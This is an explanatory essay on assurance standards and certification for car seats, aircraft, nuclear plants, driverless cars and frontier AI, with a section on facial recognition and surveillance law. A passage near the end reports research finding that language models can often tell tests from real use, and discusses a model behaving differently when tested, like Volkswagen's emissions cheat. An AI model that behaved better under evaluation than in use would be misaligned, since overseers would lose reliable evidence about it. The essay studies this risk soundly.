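# High-assurance standards for advanced AI, and the use of AI in public security

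## Standards, certificates and limits on surveillance: the basics

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets requirements for a product, process or organisation. Engineers use standards to build assurance, which is justified confidence that a system meets a stated claim, based on evidence others can check. Airliners and nuclear plants need high assurance, meaning assurance strong enough for uses where a failure could kill people or cause other grave harm. Some researchers and governments want the same for the most capable AI systems, so that a hospital or a power company can use them without taking the developer's word that they are safe. Police forces and security services already use AI to recognise faces and search records. Good engineering addresses only some of the concerns about these uses, because a camera system that works exactly as its maker promised can help find a missing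 child or help a government list everyone who came to a protest.

### A child car seat, from standard to recall

Standards are easiest to understand through an ordinary product, such as a child car seat. In Europe a new seat has to meet *Regulation No 129* (2014), a set of requirements from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) that governments have since amended. The regulation is legally binding but works as a standard. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes performance standards from design standards. A performance standard for a water pipe sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and leaves the material to the manufacturer, whereas a design standard might require copper of a given thickness. Regulation No 129 is mostly a performance standard, because it limits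 what may happen to a dummy in a crash. In the 2014 text, the head of a small dummy may undergo at most 75 times the acceleration of gravity in a frontal impact, and the chest at most 55 times, not counting spikes shorter than three milliseconds. The manufacturer mostly decides how to meet these limits, but the regulation also contains a few design rules, such as the requirement that the button that opens the buckle be red.

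Conformity assessment means checking whether something meets a standard or legal requirement. Either its maker or an outside body can do this, and UNECE uses both routes for the same seat. The maker sends samples to an outside laboratory (a "technical service" in the rules), whose staff strap in dummies and crash the seat on a trolley, open and close the buckle about 5,000 times, and leave the metal parts in salt mist for 50 hours. For toxic or flammable materials, the maker only has to declare in writing that the seat complies, and the laboratory may check this. According to Carnahan and Phelps, a maker's declaration is generally enough where a faulty product would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with offenders.

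Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the best-known publisher of standards, does not issue certificates itself, according to its *Conformity assessment*. A national authority grants car seats a "type approval", and each approved seat carries a letter E in a circle with the number of the approving country.

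A type approval covers a design but rests on a handful of samples, which a maker might have built with special care, so checks continue at the factory. The laboratory takes five seats at random from the first batch and crash-tests them under the conditions that threw the dummy's head furthest forward during approval. If L is the limit for that movement, no seat may exceed 1.05L, and the mean of the five results plus their standard deviation may not exceed L. For example, if L is 500 mm, five seats that average 490 mm with a standard deviation of 15 mm would fail, because 490 + 15 = 505. After that, the authority normally checks the factory's controls twice a year, and the maker has to report every modification.

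Accreditation is official recognition that a certifying body is competent to certify, and accreditors assess testing laboratories in the same way. In its *Certificate of Appointment* (2024), for instance, Ireland's standards authority, NSAI, appoints a German laboratory to test under UN vehicle rules, and an annex lists the relevant accreditation. For vehicle approvals in general, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) requires test laboratories to meet ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for competent testing. Accreditors have no equivalent body above them. As Carnahan and Phelps explain, they declare their own compliance with another standard, and they also assess one another through organised systems.

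The last step is removal from sale. An authority may withdraw an approval if seats fail the random checks or do not match the approved type, and market surveillance officials can take products from shops and test them. The European Commission's *EU testing of child car seats reveals multiple failures* (2026) describes a campaign in which officials in eight countries picked nine seats at random. A laboratory crash-tested them at 50 km/h from the front, 30 km/h from the rear and 24 km/h from the side. Seven failed; headrests broke, and some seats gave the head, neck and chest too little protection. By April 2026, two recalls had followed and officials were still assessing what else to do. Smaller faults can also lead to a recall. The British government notice *Product Recall* concerns a Maxi-Cosi seat base with a visual indicator that could malfunction.

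Nine seats are too few to estimate a failure rate for the whole market, and the Commission names no single cause. But the campaign used the regulation's own crash tests, so either these seats differed from samples that had once passed, or something had gone wrong with their approval. In October 2025 the Swiss touring club, TCS (2025), warned against two seats that met the legal requirements but failed the club's own crash test. The maker of one of them, Chipolino, has responded to public criticism by pointing to its certificates and saying that tests by ADAC, the German motoring club, are not part of official approval.

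Both sides can be right if the clubs' test is stricter than the law's. GlobalAutoRegs' *Request for clarification regarding identification of CRS through type approval number* records a UN working party's discussion of this. A consumer expert reported failures in tests stricter than the regulation, but conceded that he had no indication that the same seats would fail the official tests. The Dutch expert warned that a stricter official test could make seats more expensive and leave some children in less suitable ones. A stricter standard therefore does not necessarily improve safety, because people may react to the higher price.

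The tests do not cover some hazards. The European Commission advises parents to check the turning mechanism of rotating seats themselves, because current rules contain no specific test for it. Carnahan and Phelps similarly argue that a standard covering only a coffee pot's cord, and not its heating element, cannot support the claim that the pot is electrically safe. A certificate is also not a warranty. According to the international vocabulary for this field, reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a statement of conformity does not by itself provide legal guarantees.

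### Three kinds of evidence, and the safety case

The most familiar kind of evidence comes from testing the finished system, as in a car crash test. Tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to try, and ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of trials. After n independent trials without a failure, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses would therefore take about three million realistic trials without a failure.

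Auditors can also check how the maker built the system, including who reviewed the design, how the company traces hazards, and what happens when a supplier changes a part. UN vehicle rules increasingly call for such checks. An amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *1958 Agreement* (2026) requires bodies that audit and certify management systems under those rules to meet an international standard themselves. A company can have orderly procedures and still make a bad product, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, consider this evidence indispensable. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development to reduce the chance of harm, and that a test such as firing a bird at a propeller is one step among many.

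The remaining kind of evidence is formal verification, a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a system meets a written specification under stated assumptions. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, roughly 3.4 × 10^38, which is too many for any laboratory to test, but a proof can cover them all. The proof does not protect against hazards that the specification leaves out, or against hardware that breaks the assumptions.

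A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. For the car seat, the main claim might be that a child of a given height is acceptably safe in a given kind of car. The author would then list hazards (the buckle opens, the head strikes the door, a parent fits the seat wrongly) and explain why the countermeasure for each is sufficient and what evidence supports that. The explanation matters as much as the evidence. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI example that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two.

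They also complain more broadly that most work on AI safety cases concentrates on the decision to release a model that already exists, whereas in older industries a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Done badly, a safety case becomes "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised AI safety cases on related grounds, arguing that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. That answers part of the objection, but the people who write a safety case usually want the system released, so much depends on whether outsiders can see and challenge their argument.

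Standards and certificates are hard to apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. Developers train a model on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so an inspector has no design showing what each part does. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) observe in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that, for many AI systems, nobody can offer a mechanistic explanation that engineers accept as proof of safety. The same input may also produce different outputs on different runs. Unlike a car seat, a frontier model has no single purpose. It may draft a school essay one minute and operate a company's computers the next, and a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Developers also update their models often, so a certificate may not describe the current version. Bisconti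 and Galisai still think standards can work, and would require measured properties that stay stable within a stated range, monitoring after release, and rules fixed in advance for when a change demands a new assessment. Other proposals, including *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), extend the assessment to the company behind the model.

### What the law asks of state surveillance

None of this determines whether a police force may use a system. In much of Europe, that question falls under the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states including the United Kingdom. Article 8 protects private life, home and correspondence, but not absolutely. A state that watches or identifies people must justify doing so on three points.

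State surveillance needs a clear legal basis. The rules must be public, and precise enough that people can foresee when the authorities may watch them and that officers cannot choose targets as they please. Surveillance also needs a legitimate aim, such as national security, public safety or the prevention of crime. Governments seldom lose on that point, since the permitted aims are broad. The hard arguments are mostly about proportionality, the legal test of whether an interference with a right is no greater than its aim justifies. Judges ask whether the measure helps, whether something less intrusive would work, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm to everyone affected, including people who are not suspected of anything.

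Suppose police scan every face in a railway station to find a man who has threatened to bomb it. Now suppose they scan the same faces, with the same equipment and error rate, to find people with unpaid parking fines. A laboratory report on the equipment would be the same in both cases, but a court might well reach opposite conclusions.

States also have a duty to protect life, under Article 2 of the Convention. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998) the European Court of Human Rights held that authorities must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life from someone's criminal acts. Supporters of police technology can therefore appeal to rights just as its opponents do, including the rights of people whose murders police could have prevented. The Court also held that police must respect the limits on their powers, including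 those that protect private life, so the duty does not give them a general licence to watch everyone. Opponents of a surveillance system usually accept the duty but doubt that the system prevents enough harm to justify its effects on everyone else, or fear that people who expect cameras to identify them will stay away from lawful protests.

### How face matching works

Whether a use of facial recognition is proportionate depends partly on its accuracy. The software uses a neural network to turn each picture of a face into a template, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for different people. The software then compares two templates and calculates a similarity score. This score is not the probability that the two pictures show the same person, and a bad camera angle or ten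 years of ageing can lower it.

Someone has to set the match threshold, the similarity score above which the system reports a possible match. A false positive is a reported match between images of two different people, and a missed match is a pair of images of the same person that scores below the threshold. Some pairs of different people score higher than some pairs of the same person, so no threshold eliminates both kinds of error. Raising the threshold removes some false positives but adds some missed matches.

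To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose 50,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist, the set of faces police are looking for in that deployment.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted people found | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| False positives among the others | 1 in 1,000, about 50 people | 1 in 10,000, about 5 people |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 9 of 59, about 15% | 7 of 12, about 58% |

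At the lower threshold, the software correctly ignores 99.9 per cent of the people police are not looking for, but there are so many of them that most alerts still identify the wrong person. The higher threshold results in false alerts for about 45 fewer people but misses two more wanted people.

A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts. If each comparison has a small chance p of a false match and the list holds N faces, a passer-by who is not on it has a chance of about N × p of setting off an alert, provided that the comparisons are roughly independent and N × p is small. With p at one in ten million and 10,000 faces on the list, the chance is one in a thousand, the rate in the left-hand column. Doubling the list roughly doubles the false alerts, even if the software stays the same. An average error rate can also hide higher rates for some groups of people.

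For reasons like these, Bisconti and Galisai want the logs of remote biometric identification systems to record which thresholds the operators applied, which data they used to enrol faces, and which person validated a match. Engineers can measure both kinds of error at any threshold, but those measurements don't determine how many mistaken stops are acceptable for one arrest, whose faces belong on the list, or where the camera should stand. Nine cases, from aircraft certification to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, raise the same questions: what can a test or certificate establish about an AI system, and who then decides who may use it and for what?

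## Aircraft, nuclear plants and driverless cars: how high assurance is earned

A few parts of an airliner could kill everyone on board if they failed, while the failure of many others would only be an inconvenience. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, therefore requires more rigour where a failure would be more severe. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the permitted probability of failure at each level of severity. The right-hand column of the table below lists the matching levels of DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, and the number of objectives in each.

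| Severity of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D (26 objectives) |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C (62) |
| Hazardous | Overloaded crew, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million | B (69) |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A (71) |

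The one-in-a-billion figure applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. It goes back to the British rules for Concorde in the 1960s. At that time, severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and regulators attributed roughly a tenth of them to faulty systems, so they set a limit of one in ten million flight hours for all such failures combined. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each.

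The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability of failure. Engineers must assume that any single component will fail, however unlikely that is, and design the aircraft to survive it. The agency counts two failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so a second hydraulic line adds little if the same burst tyre could cut both. It also treats the calculated probability as an aid to engineering judgement, because data on component failures are seldom precise.

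### Why the software standard has no failure rate

These calculations suit parts that wear out, but a mistake in a program is there from the start and causes a problem whenever a particular combination of inputs triggers it. The FAA accepts that engineers often cannot test every state of a complex system, so it asks for "development assurance", which is planned work to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, design and code.

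For software, that usually means DO-178C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises the standard as one acceptable route to approval, and a company that chooses it should satisfy every objective for the assigned level. The company must write plans and detailed requirements, trace each requirement to code and tests, and have people outside the development team do some of the checking. At level A, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program may reverse the engines' thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, one test must change only whether the wheels are on the ground, and another only whether the lever has been pulled. Rushby (2011) points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that such tests also expose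 code that no requirement calls for.

None of these objectives sets a failure probability for the code. A passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that this is because methods for predicting software reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". But level A software may have to fail a hundred times less often than level B software, and it is not obvious how two more objectives could achieve that. Rushby discusses this puzzle at length.

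His answer starts from the possibility that a program is perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure. Then

P(failure) ≤ P(program is imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect).

Aircraft certifiers in effect assume that an imperfect program will fail, so development work has to make the chance of imperfection tiny. Rushby doubts that this chance gets as low as one in a billion. Several incidents had involved software with far fewer than a billion hours of use, and he guessed that recent software failed about once in ten million hours, or more often. He suggested that the standard might reduce the chance of an imperfect program only to about one in 10,000, and that heavy testing of complete aircraft provided the remaining assurance.

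The safety record was still excellent. When Rushby wrote, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. By then, software that warns pilots when they are flying toward the ground had largely eliminated a type of accident that once caused half of all aviation deaths. He partly credits careful accident investigation, slow changes in design and experienced companies. In a later report for the FAA, NASA researchers wrote out the safety argument that DO-178C leaves implicit, which makes it easier to see what each objective contributes.

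### The nuclear regulator's safety goals

In its policy statement *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants* (1986), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set two goals for the risk to people who live near a plant. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the average person's risk of sudden accidental death within about a mile of the plant. Within ten miles, the risk of cancer death from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes. These limits come to roughly one death a year per two million people and one per 500,000, respectively.

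Engineers cannot measure such small risks directly, so the Commission also uses a benchmark that a reactor's core should be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation. If each of roughly 94 American reactors only just met it, the country could expect one such accident about every 106 years. The Commission uses these figures to judge its rules and proposed changes to plants, but does not require each operator to prove compliance with the health goals.

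Analysts estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities along a chain of events. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 50 years, and its two emergency generators each fail to start one time in 30. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power about once in 45,000 years. That estimate would be far too low if a single cause could disable both generators. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the 2011 tsunami disabled nearly all the emergency generators at once.

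Nuclear regulators also treat software differently from aviation regulators. According to Rushby, they assume that reactor shutdown software contains faults, and they ask for extensive random testing to show that it fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. About 3,000 realistic tests without a failure would be enough, which a laboratory can manage.

### What testing can show

That number comes from the 3/n rule for failure-free trials, which takes only a short calculation to derive. Suppose a system fails on each trial with an unknown probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

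(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is p ≈ 3/n. To lower the bound to one failure per billion hours, a company would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take one machine running day and night some 340,000 years, or a thousand machines 340 years.

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing alone cannot show that aircraft software is reliable enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy would take more than a million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another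 route in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If an observer knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%.

Developers who correct each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement may still need impractically long tests, because the most frequent faults disappear first and those that remain can be extremely rare. In data on some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from one experimental program and found that testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take some 340,000 years. Each repair may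 also introduce a new fault, which weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. But people tend to make mistakes on the same hard problems. When the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Using the majority answer can still help, but nobody can assume failures will be as rare as that calculation suggests, and measuring the true rate directly would again take far too long.

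Littlewood and Strigini show that a developer's good record adds less confidence than one might expect. If all n products made by a method have been sufficiently reliable, an observer who knew nothing beforehand should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is about 92 per cent after ten successes.

The one-in-a-billion target seems reasonable to Littlewood and Strigini. Over 30 years, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it for one critical system would have about a 10 per cent chance of a failure of that system. But they argue that no one could demonstrate in advance that complex software met the target. So an airliner's high assurance comes partly from a design that tolerates failures, partly from disciplined development, and partly from millions of hours in service after approval.

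### Driverless cars and the cost of waiting

Driverless cars face an easier comparison, because human drivers crash much more often than airliners do. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same calculation for injuries gives only 3.9 million miles. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

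Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since gathered much of this evidence on public roads. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared its crash rates with those of human drivers, using 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with the federal government and human crashes from police records, and adjusted the human rates for where Waymo's cars drive and for injuries that people never report. Compared with this human benchmark, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, and 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. By September 2025 the company's public data covered 127 million miles and showed about 90 per cent fewer serious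 crashes than the human benchmark.

These differences are large, and it would be hard to explain them all by the choice of benchmark. But Waymo employees wrote the study, and the serious-injury figure is based on a handful of crashes. Waymo also chooses where its cars operate, and in this period they carried passengers mostly on city streets in mild climates. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A separate study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this by also comparing the taxis with newer human-driven cars. It still found about 90 per cent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. For deaths, 127 million miles is less than half of RAND's minimum. The zero-failure formula also no longer applies, because Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in which a speeding driver hit a row of stopped cars, one of them an empty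 Waymo.

An average crash rate can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Officials at Austin's school district had counted about 20 violations, some after Waymo had tried to fix the problem. No child had been hurt in those cases, so the fault did not show up in the crash statistics.

If regulators had demanded RAND's 275 million miles before any member of the public could ride, Waymo would have had to drive them without paying passengers. People would have kept making the same journeys with human drivers, who injure more people per mile. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and her colleague David Groves modelled the effect of this kind of delay. They found that allowing cars to be sold once they were just 10 per cent safer than the average driver generally saved more lives than waiting until they were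 nearly perfect, in some scenarios more than half a million over several decades. The result depends on the cars improving with use and on the public not turning against them after early accidents.

The second condition failed at Cruise, Waymo's former rival. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company later admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business in 2024. California grants permission in stages, first with a safety driver, then without one, and then for paying passengers. This looks better than either extreme, since it exposes relatively few people while the evidence is weak and still lets companies collect more.

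### The Boeing 737 MAX

Staged permission and careful standards both depend on the regulator knowing what it is approving. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise more in certain manoeuvres. To make the aircraft handle like its predecessors, engineers added a program named MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, false readings from a sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to climb. The two crashes killed 346 people.

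Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board explained in 2019 that the company had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counteract the problem. Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. The ban on single points of failure applies to catastrophic conditions, so this classification allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time. Rushby had written years earlier that practically all failures of flight software came from bad requirements, not programming errors. MCAS fits that pattern, because the program did what Boeing had specified.

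FAA staff did not check most of this themselves. American law lets the agency appoint a manufacturer's employees to examine designs on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people belonged to this system, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The case for delegation is a serious one. Rushby acknowledged the apparent conflict of interest but noted that insiders may know a system more intimately than outside reviewers, and that appointing them lets more people work on oversight.

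But insiders help only if what they know reaches the regulator. Early in development, MCAS worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and allowed up to 2.5 degrees, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on pilot training, and as a result pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022. A House of Representatives committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS activation and had judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

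After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after that estimate.

The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once per event, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gave the FAA more say over who acts on its behalf, and restricted delegation for new critical features. In 2024 guidance that implements part of that law, the FAA asks manufacturers to document failure modes and the time pilots need to respond. Manufacturers should now verify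 that the crew will notice a warning and can realistically act on it, and should change the design if not. The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of a pilot's mistake, so the one-in-a-billion figure depends on an unquantified judgement about people.

### Where frontier AI breaks the assumptions

Some of this experience carries over to AI, though the statistical arguments are harder to transfer. Developers can classify failures by severity, make sure no single model can cause a disaster alone, and report accidents honestly. Feakins and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a company worried about chemical or biological weapons should consider changing how it trains a model, as an aircraft designer would change a part, rather than only testing the result. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has proposed safety tiers for AI that borrow from these industries.

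The 3/n bound assumes that trials are independent and drawn from the conditions the system will meet in use. Some users of an AI model, however, search for its weaknesses and share what they find. Suppose one sentence in a billion makes a model break its safety rules. A tester who picks sentences at random will almost certainly miss it, but once somebody publishes it, thousands of people may type it on the same day. Every copy of the model has the same weakness, so using a second copy as a backup doesn't protect against it.

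The bound also describes one fixed system. When engineers change approved aircraft software, the FAA expects them to work out what the change could affect and repeat the necessary checks. Further training may alter numbers throughout a neural network, leaving no small part to recheck on its own. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a company building a product on another firm's model may not control, or even know about, an update. Waymo changes its software too, but it can keep counting crashes on similar streets, and most people agree on what counts as a crash.

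Aircraft engineers know roughly what an aircraft will have to do, and they derive tests from written requirements. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of a frontier model's abilities only after training it, and that its behaviour can change with the prompt or with the tools around it. Littlewood and Strigini had already warned that reliability in one environment does not predict reliability in another. A million harmless conversations about homework are therefore weak evidence that a model will be safe when it runs a company's computers.

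Finally, a test assumes that the system behaves in the same way when nobody is testing it. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately broke this assumption by programming diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. An AI model might learn to recognise tests without being programmed to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently in it. But if it did, more tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves when tested.

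## The Future of Life Institute's tiered standards

In *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), the Future of Life Institute proposed basing safety requirements on an AI system's abilities. Aircraft regulators base theirs on how bad a particular failure would be, but nobody can list a general-purpose AI system's possible failures in advance. Under the proposal, the more a system can do, and the less it needs people to do it, the stronger the evidence its maker would have to produce. The requirements range from none to a mathematical proof, and the institute would for now ban any system that uses more than a certain amount of computing power.

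An earlier version, the institute's *FLI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy (SSP)* (2023), had four safety levels. A system could reach a level through its abilities or through the hardware behind it. The institute wanted governments to write these levels into law and called for an immediate pause on all AI systems that did not meet them. Developers at the top level would have needed approval from the UN Security Council until governments had set up an international AI agency. The 2025 proposal sorts systems differently. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, explains the reasoning more fully in his essay *Keep the Future Human*, mainly in the chapter *How to not build AGI*.

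### Three factors and five tiers

AGI normally stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The institute suggests reading the A as "autonomous", because it thinks the worst risks come from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence.

A system has strong autonomy if it can perform tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. The institute's examples are driverless cars, robots and trading bots, but not GPT-4, OpenAI's language model from 2023. A system has strong generality if it has a wide scope, performs tasks nobody deliberately trained it to do, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but image generators do not. A system has strong intelligence if it performs as well as a human expert on the tasks it does best or, if it is a general system,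 on a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, and o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, both qualify. GPT-4 and Apple's assistant Siri do not.

A system's risk tier is the number of factors in which it is strong, unless it exceeds the limits on computing power.

| Tier | Systems | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
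|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Weak in all three factors | None | None |
| RT1 | Strong in one | None | Safety audits by national authorities, who try to provoke failures with and without access to the system's internals |
| RT2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | National authorities approve the company's assessment that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level |
| RT3 | Strong in all three | The national authority approves a safety and security plan | National authorities certify a formal verification that the system meets its specifications, including cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch nobody can remove, and robustness to malicious use |
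| RT4 | More than 10^27 operations in training, or more than 10^20 per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

An operation here is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. By Aguirre's rough conversion, about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips together perform 10^20 operations per second. A computer running at that speed would reach the training limit in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The institute's table does not define what counts as one system for the speed limit. If regulators counted all copies of a popular chatbot as one system, the limit would be much stricter than if they counted each copy separately.

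The country where the laboratory is located has authority over training duties, but deployment needs approval in every country where people can use the system. A company would therefore need 30 approvals to offer an RT2 system in 30 countries. Countries accept one another's approvals under UN vehicle rules, but the institute does not propose anything similar.

The institute calls its goal "Tool AI", which it defines as AI that people can control "with an assurance level commensurate with its Risk Tier". This definition is broader than the everyday meaning of a tool as something that does one job when someone picks it up. Even a fully general, autonomous system would count as Tool AI if its maker could prove it controllable.

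### The comparison with reactors and medicines

The institute presents RT2's numerical limits as normal practice in other industries. It wrongly claims that the United States allows a nuclear plant only if government-appointed experts approve a company study that puts the annual risk of a meltdown below one in a million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark is one in 10,000 a year, and plants do not have to prove that they meet it. The Commission's 1986 policy statement gives one in a million as a guideline for large releases of radioactive material, which normally happen only if the containment also fails. Most American reactors now running were licensed before the Commission asked operators for such risk studies. Designers of new reactors must submit one, and some calculate an annual risk of core damage below one in a million.

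The institute also oversimplifies the comparison with medicines when it says that the US Food and Drug Administration approves only drugs whose side effects it has quantified below an acceptable level. The agency weighs side effects against benefits, and may accept effects in a cancer drug that it would never accept in a headache pill.

Regulators quantify risk, but less strictly than the institute suggests and with more room for judgement. RT2 as written limits the risk of major harm and does not mention benefits, so a fleet of driverless cars that killed 500 people a year while preventing 5,000 deaths might fail it. The proposal lets authorities set the limit, so they could allow more risk for very useful systems.

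### Four systems in the tiers

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong | RT1 |
| Good driverless taxi | Strong | Weak | Probably strong | RT2 |
| Frontier agent in late 2026 | Strong | Strong | Strong | RT3 |
| Police face matching | Weak | Weak | Depends on accuracy | RT0 or RT1 |

The institute puts AlphaFold in RT1. It also classes driverless cars as strong in autonomy and weak in generality, but does not score their intelligence. A car that drove worse than people would be in RT1. Waymo's taxis have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which suggests they belong in RT2. A company could therefore face stricter duties because its cars had become safer. The company would also have to bound the risk before deployment, although the best evidence comes from driving on public roads. California's staged permits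 deal with this problem, but the institute's table has no equivalent.

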